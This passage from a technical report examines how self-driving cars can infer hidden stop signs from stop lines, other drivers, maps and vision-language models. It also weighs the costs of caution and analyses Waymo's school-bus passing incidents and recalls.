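- cars on the other three roads that halt and then cross one at a time.

The table compares five possible explanations.

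| Hypothesis | Explains the stop line | Explains the octagon | Explains cars halting in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four roads have stop signs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Only this road and the one opposite have stop signs | Yes | Yes | Only the oncoming cars |
| Only the road opposite has a stop sign | No | Yes | Only the oncoming cars |
| Working traffic lights control the junction | Yes | No | No, cars would cross in groups |
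| A hidden pedestrian or vehicle blocks the way | No | No | Partly |

The first hypothesis explains the most. A program could also explain everything by combining three separate assumptions, such as an old stop line, a sign for oncoming traffic only and a temporary blockage. A program that picks the explanation with the fewest assumptions would therefore choose the all-way stop. Counting assumptions is crude, though, because one very unlikely assumption can be less probable than two ordinary ones together.

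The car has a stop sign under both of the first two hypotheses, so it must stop whichever is true. The difference matters when it starts again, because cross traffic also has to stop at an all-way stop but not in the second case. Inferring an all-way stop is therefore safer as a reason to stop than as a reason to expect others to stop, since a car that infers it wrongly could pull out in front of a driver who has no sign.

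New information could count against the conclusion in two ways. If the truck drives off and reveals a give-way triangle, this rebuts the conclusion directly. If the camera detects an officer directing the cars, the fact that they stopped no longer suggests a stop sign. This undercuts one clue but leaves the stop line and the octagon as evidence.

Suchan, Bhatt and Varadarajan (2019), in *Out of Sight But Not Out of Mind*, used answer set programming for this kind of search. Their system explains what happens to road users that disappear from view, such as a motorcycle behind a car. In the version described in *Commonsense Visual Sensemaking for Autonomous Driving* (2020), the program can assume statements such as `hidden_by(track1, track2)`. Constraints remove impossible combinations, and the program looks for the explanation that best matches the detections and assumes the fewest events.

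This kind of explanation starts from an object the system has already detected. Spatial memorization handles the same situation for signs, because a car that saw the stop sign before the truck arrived can remember it. In the example above, the car never saw the sign, so it has to infer it from other clues.

### Using rules to correct perception

The AUTO-DISCERN prototype of 2021 was an early step towards such a system. Kothawade and colleagues list inferring hidden parts of objects among the abilities a driver needs, and the logic language they used supports abduction. But their driving rules accept the facts from perception as true, so the program's decisions are correct only if those facts are correct, which they are not when a stop sign is hidden. They timed the program on hand-annotated street scenes, where it averaged between 0.1 and 0.4 seconds per image.

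Later work from the same university uses rules to question the inputs. Kimbrell (2025), in *Commonsense Reasoning-Aided Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, describes a program that compares what a neural network detects with what nearby vehicles are doing. One rule, slightly simplified, identifies a red light that the network has missed:

`missed_red_light ← intersection, group_crossing`

If a group of vehicles is crossing in front of the car, the light facing the car is probably red. The January 2026 follow-up by Kimbrell and colleagues adds a rule about the vehicle ahead and requires that the car is not itself part of the moving group:

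`red_light ← intersection, stopped_vehicle_in_front`

`red_light ← intersection, group_crossing, not car_in_group`

Two vehicles are enough to form a group if they make the same manoeuvre close together within 20 seconds. When the rules and the network disagree, the combined system follows the rules.

Both papers tested the method on recordings from the CARLA driving simulator, with 100 or 200 vehicles and weather that made the lights harder to recognise. The 2025 paper counted only frames containing behaviour that the rules could use. The rules alone were right in 96.3 percent of these frames with 100 vehicles and in all of them with 200. The 2026 paper also excluded the first few frames after a light turned green, when the rules had not had time to detect a new group. It reports that the rules were around 95 percent accurate, with a low of 70 percent.

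The detector and the combined system had to judge every frame. The last column of the table shows the accuracy of a system that always gives the more common answer, "red" or "not red". The papers do not report this figure, but it can be estimated from their other results.

| Recording | Detector alone | Combined system | Always the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town 1, 100 vehicles | 47.9% | 95.5% | 56% |
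| Town 1, 200 vehicles | 76.3% | 83.9% | 76% |
| Town 2, 100 vehicles | 24.5% | 66.7% | 78% |
| Town 2, 200 vehicles | 50.7% | 84.2% | about 50% |
| Town 3, 100 vehicles | 40.8% | 55.0% | 56% |
| Town 3, 200 vehicles | 25.7% | 81.3% | 81% |
| Town 4, 100 vehicles | 35.2% | 40.6% | 68% |
| Town 4, 200 vehicles | 62.7% | 69.3% | 68% |

The 2025 paper gives the combined score in the first row as 95.5 percent, and the 2026 paper gives it as 85.5 percent. Their other figures for this recording are almost identical and imply 95.5 percent, so 85.5 percent is probably a misprint.

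The rules improved on the detector's accuracy in every recording, by between 5 and 56 percentage points, but the detector was so poor that it was easy to improve on. The combined system was clearly better than a constant answer in three recordings, about equal in three and clearly worse in two. This comparison makes the gains less impressive, although a constant answer could not replace the rules, because a car that always assumed a red light would never cross a junction.

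The share of red lights found is more relevant to safety. It rose from 14 to 99 percent in the first recording, but only from 8 to 21 percent in the weakest recording. More vehicles did not reliably help. Accuracy improved more with 100 vehicles than with 200 in Towns 1 and 2, but more with 200 in Towns 3 and 4.

Some of these samples are also small. The percentages for Town 1 are consistent with 309 frames in the 100-vehicle setting and only 93 in the 200-vehicle setting. In the smaller set, they imply that the detector found 9 of the 22 red-light frames and the combined system found 16. Successive frames tend to show the same cars at the same light, so they are not independent tests.

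The second task was to detect a stopped vehicle blocking the lane ahead. If a group of vehicles changes lane and there is no junction to account for it, the rules infer an obstacle. The 2026 paper used four short recordings from Town 3, three with around 20 vehicles and one with around 10. The detector found the obstacle in 23 to 93 percent of frames, depending on how well the camera could see it, and the combined system found it in every frame.

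That perfect score is weak evidence because every frame contained an obstacle and every recording included a group changing lane. A program that always answered "obstacle" would also have scored 100 percent. The test therefore did not measure how often the rule would wrongly infer an obstacle when several drivers changed lane for another reason. The rule also assumes there is no junction to explain the manoeuvre if none is detected (negation as failure), so if perception misses a junction, ordinary lane changes before a turn could look like evidence of an obstacle.

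### From traffic lights to stop signs

Data from real roads gives better evidence that the state of a traffic light can be inferred from traffic. *Improving Traffic Signal Data Quality for the Waymo Open Motion Dataset* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) used vehicle movements to fill gaps in Waymo's recordings of more than 360,000 scenes with traffic lights. If a vehicle approaches the stop line fast without braking, its light is probably green. The method also uses the rule that conflicting directions do not get a green light together, which leaves ten possible combinations at a standard four-way junction.

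The recordings lacked 71.7 percent of the light states, and the method filled in all of them. In a simulated junction where the researchers knew the true states, it was correct at least 96 percent of the time. On the real recordings, the share of scenes in which someone appeared to run a red light fell from 15.7 to 2.9 percent. This check is less independent, because the method chooses light states partly to agree with the vehicles' movements. To infer the lights at a given moment, the method also uses movements from the following second, which a car deciding in real time does not have.

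The CARLA papers offer only conjecture about stop signs. Kimbrell and colleagues give a motivating example in which a group of cars ahead doesn't stop for what looks like a stop sign, so perhaps the driver has misread it. They also suggest that the behaviour of nearby vehicles could help classify an uncertain sign, but they report no stop-sign experiment.

The results for traffic lights don't carry over easily to signs. A group crossing in front of the car is good evidence of a red light because the signals separate conflicting traffic. At a junction without lights, the same group could cross whether the car's road had a stop sign, a give-way sign or no sign. To infer a stop sign, the system usually has to watch how vehicles behave on the car's road.

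### The argument from other drivers

Suppose that the car ahead halts at the junction and then drives on. The argument that there is a stop sign rests on three premises:

1. The driver can see the sign.
2. Drivers obey stop signs.
3. The halt has no likelier cause.

A driver directly ahead in the same lane is the most likely to see the sign, because they may already be past the truck that hides it. Drivers on the other roads see their own signs, so their behaviour is only indirect evidence about this one. A local driver who can't see the sign may still remember it, in which case their stopping would be useful evidence.

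The second premise is often false. In *Glucose Control, Sleep, Obesity, and Real-World Driver Safety at Stop Intersections*, Barnwal, Sharma and colleagues (2022) recorded 32 people driving their own cars for four weeks, mostly around Omaha, Nebraska. On the 1,660 approaches to stop signs where no other vehicle or pedestrian affected the driver, drivers stopped fully 347 times, slowed without stopping 1,036 times and passed through at their original speed 277 times.

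Drivers made a full stop only 21 percent of the time. The sample is small, and 18 of the drivers had type 1 diabetes, the subject of the study. Reviewers counted a stop as full only if it lasted at least two seconds, so some shorter stops may have been recorded as rolling stops. Even so, a program that predicts most drivers will stop fully would be wrong about these drivers.

The next table uses their behaviour to update a 30 percent chance of a hidden stop sign. The figures for junctions without a sign are invented.

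| What the car ahead does | How often with a stop sign | How often without one | Chance of a sign afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops fully | 21% | 1% | 90% |
| Slows but keeps rolling | 62% | 9% | 75% |
| Does not slow | 17% | 90% | 7% |

A full stop on a clear road is strong evidence of a hidden stop sign, but drivers seldom stop fully. Slowing is weaker evidence but far more common, so a system should look for it too. If the system records only whether a car stopped, both lower rows count as "did not stop". A car that doesn't stop then lowers the chance of a sign only from 30 to about 25 percent, because most drivers don't stop fully at real stop signs either.

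The third premise fails whenever traffic gives drivers another reason to stop. In the same study, drivers stopped fully on 681 (85 percent) of the 798 approaches where a crossing vehicle affected them. If 60 percent would also stop for crossing traffic at a junction without a stop sign, seeing a driver stop fully would raise the estimated chance of a sign only from 30 to 38 percent.

The crossing vehicle may itself be hidden. In a scene from *Multi-Agent Variational Occlusion Inference Using People as Sensors* (2021), four drivers are waiting for a vehicle that the automated car cannot see. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (2025) describes a similar case where a building blocks the view to the left. When a car from the right slows to a rolling stop, the automated car infers that there is an oncoming vehicle behind the building.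 These researchers treat stopped cars as evidence of hidden traffic, but the same behaviour could be evidence of a hidden sign.

*Interpretable Goal Recognition in the Presence of Occluded Factors for Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) handles this uncertainty by listing every combination of hidden objects that fits the observations. If there are k places where something could be hidden, there are up to 2^k combinations. For example, one possible stop sign and one possible vehicle give four combinations, and the three with at least one hidden object could explain why a car has stopped. Watching whether the car stays stopped longer than a stop sign requires would help to distinguish between those three.

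#### An empty road, a queue and a shared habit

On an empty road, there are no other drivers whose reactions could reveal a hidden stop sign, so the chance that there is one stays at 30 percent. Rules based on group behaviour also cannot be applied there, however accurate they are in traffic.

A queue adds little evidence of a hidden sign. Each driver stops because the one in front has stopped, so ten stationary cars may reflect a single cause. In Barnwal and colleagues' study, drivers stopped fully on 47 percent of approaches when a vehicle ahead affected them, more than twice the rate on undisturbed approaches. A system should therefore give most weight to what each driver does at the front of the queue. If each one pauses at the line and then crosses alone, a stop sign becomes more likely than a traffic jam.

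The worst case is a road where everyone breaks the rule. If three cars in a row pass a hidden stop sign without slowing and the system treats them as independent evidence, its estimate of the chance that a sign is there drops from 30 percent to about 0.3 percent. But the drivers may share a local habit or be following one another, as several drivers may have done when they passed a stopped bus in Austin. In that case, observing more cars would make the system more confident in the wrong answer.

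The motivating example in the 2026 CARLA paper has the same weakness. Other drivers may ignore a stop sign that the car has read correctly. If the camera clearly sees the octagon and the word STOP, the car should not remove the sign from its facts on the basis of their behaviour alone. A designer can reduce the risk by letting other drivers' behaviour add a possible stop sign but not remove one that the car has clearly seen.

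### Maps as a second source

A map can show a stop sign that a truck is hiding, even when no one else is on the road. The maps in Waymo's public dataset, for example, include stop sign locations, according to Yan and colleagues. A recent and accurate map entry can be better evidence of a hidden sign than the behaviour of several drivers.

A map entry can also be out of date. If the authorities replaced a stop sign with a give-way sign last week, the map may still show the stop sign and the old stop line may still be visible. The two clues would then agree and both be wrong. They are not fully independent, because both record how the junction used to work.

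Temporary signs cause the opposite error. A crew may put up a stop sign for one day of roadworks, and a worker may carry one that is not on any map. If the system treats a missing map entry as proof that there is no sign, it applies the closed-world assumption to data that cannot be complete. The car should therefore rely less on the map when it detects cones, barriers or road workers.

Some maps infer signs from how drivers behave. *Map++* (2015) describes a method that marks a potential stop sign when at least 80 percent of recorded vehicles slow down at a junction, and a potential traffic light when at least 15 percent do. A stop sign that most drivers ignored would be missing from such a map.

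Barnwal and colleagues observed that 83 percent of drivers stopped or slowed on undisturbed approaches, which is close to the 80 percent threshold. If 83 percent were the true rate at a junction and the map used 100 independent recordings, the share would fall below 80 percent by chance about 15 percent of the time. The method could then miss the stop sign or mistake it for a traffic light.

The way a map was made also affects how to combine it with live traffic. Suppose a map gives a 90 percent chance that there is a stop sign at a spot, and three cars pass without slowing. With the rates in the earlier table, the chance falls to 6 percent if the cars are treated as independent, but only to 63 percent if they all share one habit and count as a single observation. The automated car might ignore the map at 6 percent, but would still have reason to prepare to stop at 63 percent.

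### Vision-language models and signs in context

A vision-language model takes an image and answers questions about it in words. In principle, such a model could detect the stop line, the back of the octagonal sign and the stopping cars without anyone writing a rule for each. Tests from 2025 and 2026 measure parts of this ability, but mostly with visible signs.

Reading a complicated sign is already difficult. *SignReasoner* (2026) tested several models without giving them extra training or examples. The best, InternVL3-78B, described 68.0 percent of the signs correctly, compared with 54.1 percent for a smaller version. *DriveQA* (2025) found that misleading answer choices reduced the accuracy of current models, including GPT-4o. Extra training helped, especially with guide signs and temporary roadwork signs, but accuracy on those signs still did not consistently exceed 90 percent.

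Working out which lanes a sign governs comes closer to reading the sign in context. In *Reasoning to Regulate*, Luo, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained models to reason step by step about the sign and the road layout. They used the MapDR dataset, which links the rules on each sign to the lanes where they apply, and report a significant improvement in accuracy. However, the task tests only where the rules apply, and the model can read the sign.

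Noe and colleagues hid parts of signs but showed each sign without a road around it, so GPT-4o had no stop line or other cars to reason from. Asking it to think through the image in steps raised its average quality score from 4.94 to 5.33 out of ten. Dividing the work among three specialised copies of the model lowered the score to 3.41. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may do better.

Driving software also does badly when it has no explicit information about signs. *TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues, 2026) tested planners, which choose a car's path from a description of the scene instead of camera images. A planner succeeded if it reached its destination without violating the sign. Standard planners, which had no explicit access to the traffic rules, averaged success rates of only 2.9 to 9.0 percent. One improved from 5.9 to 72.3 percent after the researchers added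 the signs to its input and trained it on examples of driving that obeyed them. These two figures alone do not separate the effect of the added signs from that of the training. They also reveal little about how far context could replace a sign on a real road, because the researchers placed the signs on stretches of map by computer, whereas real junctions often have stop lines, worn paint and local driving habits that reflect the sign.

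Researchers could test directly whether a model can infer a hidden stop sign by digitally covering the signs in photographs of real junctions and leaving everything else visible. They would mix these with similar photographs in which the same kind of cover hides an empty roadside, then ask the model whether a stop sign is likely to be behind the cover. The empty roadsides would show whether the model simply answers yes every time. The researchers could also remove the stop line or the other cars to see which clues the model uses.

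## Graceful recovery when the rules cannot settle the case

A car can check its camera, its map and the behaviour of other drivers and still estimate a 20 percent chance of a hidden stop sign, with a few seconds to decide what to do. Graceful recovery means reaching the right behaviour, or a safe substitute with acceptable drawbacks, after an assumption behind the rules has failed. The assumption may be that the camera can see every sign, or that a person who answers a question about the scene is right.

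### Four tests

A car recovers gracefully if it passes four tests:

- It does no harm while it is in doubt.
- It carries out the right duty in the end, such as stopping at the line or waiting for a road worker's signal.
- It makes the doubt known to whoever or whatever can act on it, such as the planner, a remote worker or the engineers who review the drive.
- It makes few needless stops.

One event is enough to show that a car did harm or failed in its duty. Needless stops matter only when counted over many junctions, because a single one usually has very little effect.

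Accuracy measures how often a system reads the scene correctly, while recovery concerns what the car does the rest of the time. A car that detects 99 percent of stop signs may drive past the others at full speed, but a car with a worse detector may harm nobody if it slows wherever a truck hides the corner.

Stopping is not enough for recovery either. The table compares four ways of handling a junction where a parked truck hides the stop sign.

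| Behaviour | No harm while in doubt | Right duty in the end | Doubt made known | Few needless stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives on at full speed | Only by luck | No | No | Yes |
| Stops at every junction, with or without a sign | Usually | Yes | No | No |
| Stops and waits for staff to fetch it | Depends on where it stops | No, it never crosses | Yes | No |
| Slows, looks past the truck and stops at the sign | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the software records why it slowed | Yes |

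### Slowing, stopping and asking for help

Slowing gives the car more time to look. With the gentle braking used earlier, a car at 50 km/h needs about 39 metres to stop. If it starts braking at that distance, it will have slowed to 30 km/h by the time it is 14 metres from the line, and it can still either finish the stop or speed up again. The 25 metres it travels while slowing may be enough for the camera to see round the truck. Slowing to 30 km/h and speeding up again at the same gentle rate adds about 0.9 seconds to the journey. A full stop adds 5.6 seconds, plus any time standing still.

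If slowing does not settle the matter, the car can stop or ask a person. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines the usual terms for both in a document called J3016. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US agency that investigates transport accidents, summarises the relevant terms. A Level 4 system drives without human help within set limits. If something fails, the system should manage the failure and stop safely without anyone having to take over. Engineers call this backup behaviour the fallback, and J3016 calls the stable stop at the end of it a minimal risk condition. How small the risk is depends on where the car stops, so a lay-by is a better place than a railway crossing.

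In remote assistance, a person elsewhere gives information or advice to a car that is driving itself, whereas in remote driving that person steers the car. The Czech news site Centrum.cz reports in *Samořídící auta porušují zákony a blokují záchranáře* that, according to Waymo, its remote staff supply context and suggestions while the system keeps control of the car. The designer therefore still has to decide how much weight the software gives to their suggestions.

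If a company cannot yet trust its cars in some situation, it can also exclude that situation in advance from the system's operational design domain. This domain is the set of conditions under which the system is meant to work, and it can include limits on place, weather and time of day, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025).

### When stopping pays

Let p be the chance that a hidden stop sign applies to the car. Let M be the average cost of missing a sign and N the cost of a needless stop. The expected costs are:

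`driving on = p × M`

`stopping = (1 − p) × N`

Stopping is cheaper whenever:

`p > N / (N + M)`

If missing a sign costs ten times as much as a needless stop, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9 percent.

A ratio of ten can be right even though a crash is far worse than ten short delays, because most drivers who miss a stop sign don't hit anything. If a crash were as bad as 10,000 needless stops, and one missed sign in 1,000 led to a crash, a missed sign would be as bad, on average, as ten needless stops. These figures are invented, and the true ratio depends on the junction.

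In the earlier example, when the detector reported no sign, the chance that one was there anyway was about 2 percent with a clear view and 21 percent with a partly blocked one, allowing for some false detections. With a threshold of 9 percent, the car should drive on when the view is clear and stop when it is partly blocked. These choices do not depend much on the ratio of ten, since they are the same for any ratio between about 4 and 44. At a ratio of 3 the car should drive on in both cases, and at 50 it should stop in both.

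The 9 percent threshold assumes that the car has only two options. Suppose that slowing costs a fifth as much as a needless stop, and that it lets the car find a hidden sign in time on nine occasions out of ten. The expected costs, measured in needless stops, are then:

| Chance of a sign | Drive on | Slow and look | Stop regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| 21% | 2.10 | 0.41 | 0.79 |
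| 60% | 6.00 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

At a 21 percent chance, slowing to look has about half the expected loss of stopping regardless. With these figures, it is the best choice when the chance is between about 2 and 40 percent. It loses this advantage if the obstruction hides the sign all the way to the line, because slowing then provides no new information.

The calculation applies only to doubts about the facts, so it does not allow a car to roll past a stop sign it has clearly detected, even if the road is empty and the expected harm is tiny. Tesla's rolling-stop feature replaced the known duty to stop with a judgement about risk, and the company had to withdraw it.

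### What caution costs

A needless stop delays the passenger by only a few seconds, but it can also surprise the driver behind. In 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation after several hundred Tesla owners complained that their cars braked suddenly with nothing in the way, a problem often called phantom braking. Nobody can calculate the rate of phantom braking from these complaints alone, because many drivers never complain and the complaints don't include the miles driven without trouble.

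How hard the car brakes strongly affects whether a following driver can avoid hitting it. Suppose another car follows one second behind at 50 km/h and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. If the car in front stops gently, at 2.5 metres per second squared, the driver behind can avoid a collision by braking at about 3. If the car in front brakes at 7, the driver behind would have to brake at about 14, which ordinary tyres cannot do. A system that detects uncertainty early can brake gently, so many false alarms are tolerable, but one that detects it only in the last 15 metres must either brake hard or drive on.

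Standing still causes problems too, especially when many cars do it at once. HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix as New Crash Involving Child Raises Safety Concerns* describes a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 that left traffic lights dark. Waymo's cars stalled at the junctions and blocked streets, one emergency vehicle waited 40 minutes, and staff had to retrieve at least 63 cars. HeadTopics is a news aggregator, so the exact figures deserve some caution. Under California law, drivers must stop at a dead signal and then cross when it is safe, so a car that stopped and stayed there followed only the first part of the rule.

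On 1 March 2026, a driverless Waymo in Austin, Texas, blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting. According to Centrum.cz, the ambulance had to take another route, and firefighters reported up to five more Waymos in the way nearby. A designer who counts a needless stop as a few lost seconds leaves out events like these. They are rare, but N has to include them, just as M includes rare crashes.

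### A stop sign on the side of a bus

American school buses carry a stop sign on an arm that swings out when children get on or off, while red lights flash. The sign applies only while the bus displays these signals. Unlike at an ordinary junction, a driver who has stopped must remain stopped until the signals end. According to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026), every state requires traffic in both directions to stop on a two-lane road without a median. The laws differ for wider roads and for roads with a median. To determine whether it must stop, a car therefore needs to know whether the bus is displaying its signals, how the road is laid out and what the state's law requires.

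On 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, a driverless Waymo approached a stopped school bus from a side street on the bus's right. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then drove round the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and continued along the other side past the extended stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's fleet was then covering about two million miles a week, and the agency considered it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

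Austin's school district, Austin ISD, had cameras on its buses and soon found more cases. In a letter that autumn, it counted 19 times that Waymo vehicles had illegally passed its buses since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week. In one, a Waymo drove past moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. Five of the 19 happened after 5 November, when Waymo wrote to assure the district that a software update was in place.

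Waymo gave its explanation in a recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles. Its software includes features that keep the car from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. In some encounters, the software classified a car waiting for a school bus as possibly blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the path. The features predated the fault, which Waymo traced to a 20 August software release that changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. After that change, the software misidentified cars as being in the way.

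The account has the form of two conflicting rules, although the filing does not disclose how the software represents them:

`b1: bus_signals_active ⇒ stay_stopped`

`b2: impeding_priority_vehicle ⇒ ¬stay_stopped`

Before the fix, b2 effectively outranked b1. Waymo says the new software no longer prioritizes getting out of the way over staying stopped for a bus with active signals, which amounts to reversing that entry in the superiority relation. A wrong ranking can go unnoticed for months if the two conditions rarely hold at the same time. Here, a change to the prediction software made them coincide. Reversing the ranking is a sound repair because a mistaken prediction that the car is in the way can no longer override the requirement to stay stopped.

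Waymo's engineers found the fault in October, and the company installed the fix on the whole fleet between 5 and 17 November. Some cars may still have had the old software during the five late incidents in Austin, so those incidents do not prove that the fix failed. The filing lists 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November and no collisions. That count includes only citations that Waymo connected with this behaviour, so it can't be compared directly with Austin's 19.

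### Incidents after the fix

The incidents continued after every car had the update. Blad reports that on 19 December a Waymo in Austin drove through the opposing lane as a child prepared to cross to a waiting bus. By late January 2026 the district had counted 23 incidents. The NTSB had by then opened its own investigation, and it later investigated another illegal pass on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*.

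On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether a remedy was adequate, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency said it did so because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after 17 November 2025. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the query will look for the causes of those later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the agency keeps the total count confidential. The document opening the query lists eight traffic citations from Austin, fewer than the district's own total.

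The fix may have reduced incidents even if most of them happened after it. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months, while the period after the fix includes about nine months of school. Suppose there were ten incidents a month before the fix and four a month after it. That would make 20 before and 36 after, even though the monthly number had fallen by 60 percent. In Austin's own figures, incidents fell from 1.5 a week in the autumn to a total of four in the roughly two months before late January, which suggests some improvement, although those months included the Christmas holidays.

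Waymo says it has improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and has received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. A lack of citations is weaker evidence than a lack of incidents, because citations depend on cameras, police and the summer holidays. In December 2025 the company also told Axios that the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations (*Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). Human drivers set a low standard, since Blad cites a survey-based estimate of 42 million illegal passes a year in the United States. Testing Waymo's claim would require the number of stopped buses its cars had met as well as the number they had passed. In December 2025, NHTSA asked the company for the number of encounters.

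The public records do not show whether perception, rules or planning caused the other incidents. One car may have failed to detect the stop arm, while another may have detected it but misjudged the road layout, and the bus cameras would record the same illegal pass in both cases. Blad reports nine incidents in Atlanta since May 2025 without giving their dates, so some may have a cause that predates the August release.

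Austin ISD had asked Waymo to stop operating while its buses were picking up and dropping off students. In November 2025, Topka (2025) of NHTSA's defects office asked the company in an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, whether it would comply. Waymo declined, according to the safety researcher Phil Koopman in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*. He points out that it could also have put safety drivers in the cars, and asks what should make a company suspend operations when it has proof that its software is breaking traffic law. The four tests apply to this choice too. A pause during those hours would have prevented further harm around buses while the cause was in doubt. It would also have needlessly cancelled thousands of trips, because most of them would never have met a school bus.

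### A wrong answer on 12 January 2026

The best-documented incident took place in Austin at about 7:55 a.m. in clear, dry weather. The NTSB based its account partly on video from the bus. A school bus had stopped with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. It was in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street, an undivided road with two through lanes each way. An empty Waymo came from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. Three passenger vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

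The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth passenger vehicle went past. A remote worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt. Some press accounts get the details wrong. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) places the car behind the bus, and HeadTopics reports that the worker was confirming that no children were present.

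The Waymo did no harm while it was uncertain, because it stayed stopped. It also reported its uncertainty in words to a person who could have resolved it. The event can't show whether the car makes needless stops, since this stop was necessary. The car ultimately failed the test of doing what was required, because it accepted a wrong answer and left before the bus switched off its signals.

The wording of the question may have contributed. "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus, or that it was a school bus without active signals. Two separate questions would have made an error easier to notice, because a worker who confirmed that the vehicle was a school bus would then have had to check its lights and arms. The answer also applies only to one moment, and a bus can put out its arms a second later. The NTSB has not determined the cause of the incident and does not explain why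 the worker answered as they did.

The software could have treated the answer as evidence instead of a final decision. Suppose that the car put the chance of active signals at 95 percent, and that workers wrongly answer "No" for 2 percent of active buses and correctly answer "No" for 98 percent of inactive ones. By the rules of probability, the chance of active signals after a "No" is:

`(0.95 × 0.02) / (0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) ≈ 28%`

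That is three times the 9 percent threshold, and the threshold should be far lower here because a child may be about to cross. If passing an active bus is as bad as 1,000 needless waits, the car should stay stopped even when the chance that the bus is active is only 0.1 percent. A single "No" from a worker who is wrong 2 percent of the time would then almost never be enough to let the car go if the car had any evidence of its own that the bus was active.

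The four vehicles that passed the bus before the answer arrived could also have misled a program that treats other drivers' behaviour as evidence. The NTSB does not say whether Waymo's software used them this way.

#### Giving the stop arm priority

A designer could rank a visible stop arm above the worker's answer:

`w1: remote_says_inactive ⇒ ¬stay_stopped`

`w2: stop_arm_visible ⇒ stay_stopped`

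`w2 > w1`

This ranking would have kept the car stationary despite the "No" if the car's own perception had recorded the extended arms on 12 January. Otherwise, w2 would have had no effect and the car would have driven on as before. It is unclear from the public account whether perception recorded the arms, but the car's question suggests that it was unsure about the signals. The designer would therefore need to set a lower detection threshold for staying stopped than for other decisions.

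The rule would also cause some needless waits. Suppose that of 1,000 such questions, 900 are about buses with active signals and 100 are about inactive buses or other vehicles. Workers are wrong 2 percent of the time, and the car detects an arm on 95 percent of the active buses and on 5 percent of the rest.

| Policy | Illegal passes | Needless waits |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the worker's answer | 18 | 2 |
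| Stay if the worker or the car finds active signals | About 1 | About 7 |

With these invented figures, the rule prevents about 17 illegal passes and adds five waits. The benefit would be smaller in practice if the worker and the car relied on the same camera.

Each needless wait could be long, because a worker who can see that the "arm" is a reflection, or that a broken-down bus has left its arm out, could no longer send the car on. The rule therefore needs an exception for such cases, perhaps letting the car go if two workers each check a live picture and agree. It also needs an exception for police officers, since they can wave traffic past a bus.

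On 3 December 2025, before the incident, NHTSA asked Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance around stopped school buses and the criteria that the car or a remote worker uses to decide whether the car may proceed.

### An officer who disappears from view

Two weeks after the recall query, Waymo announced another recall, over officers who direct traffic by hand. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that it followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. According to a more detailed but sensational report from the car site AutoSpies, *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, the car stopped when an officer signalled it to on 8 May 2026. Passing traffic then blocked its view of the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward into a vehicle that came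 out from behind a large obstruction.

On this account, the car behaved as if the order had ended when the officer disappeared from its cameras. Unlike the car in Austin, it apparently asked nobody, so it failed to make its doubt known as well as doing harm. A persistence rule would keep the order in force, like the memory for hidden signs in the rooftop tests:

`hold(T+1) ← hold(T), not released(T+1)`

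Here `hold(T)` means that the car is under an order to stop at time T. The order ends only when the car detects a release, such as the officer's wave. If the officer drives away without releasing the car, it waits indefinitely unless a remote worker can release it. In that situation the worker's answer has to outrank the remembered order, although a visible stop arm should outrank the worker. Remote workers therefore can't have a single place in the ranking, and the software has to distinguish a remembered order from a signal that is still visible. Waymo finished installing its own fix on 6 November 2026, the day NHTSA opened the school-bus query.
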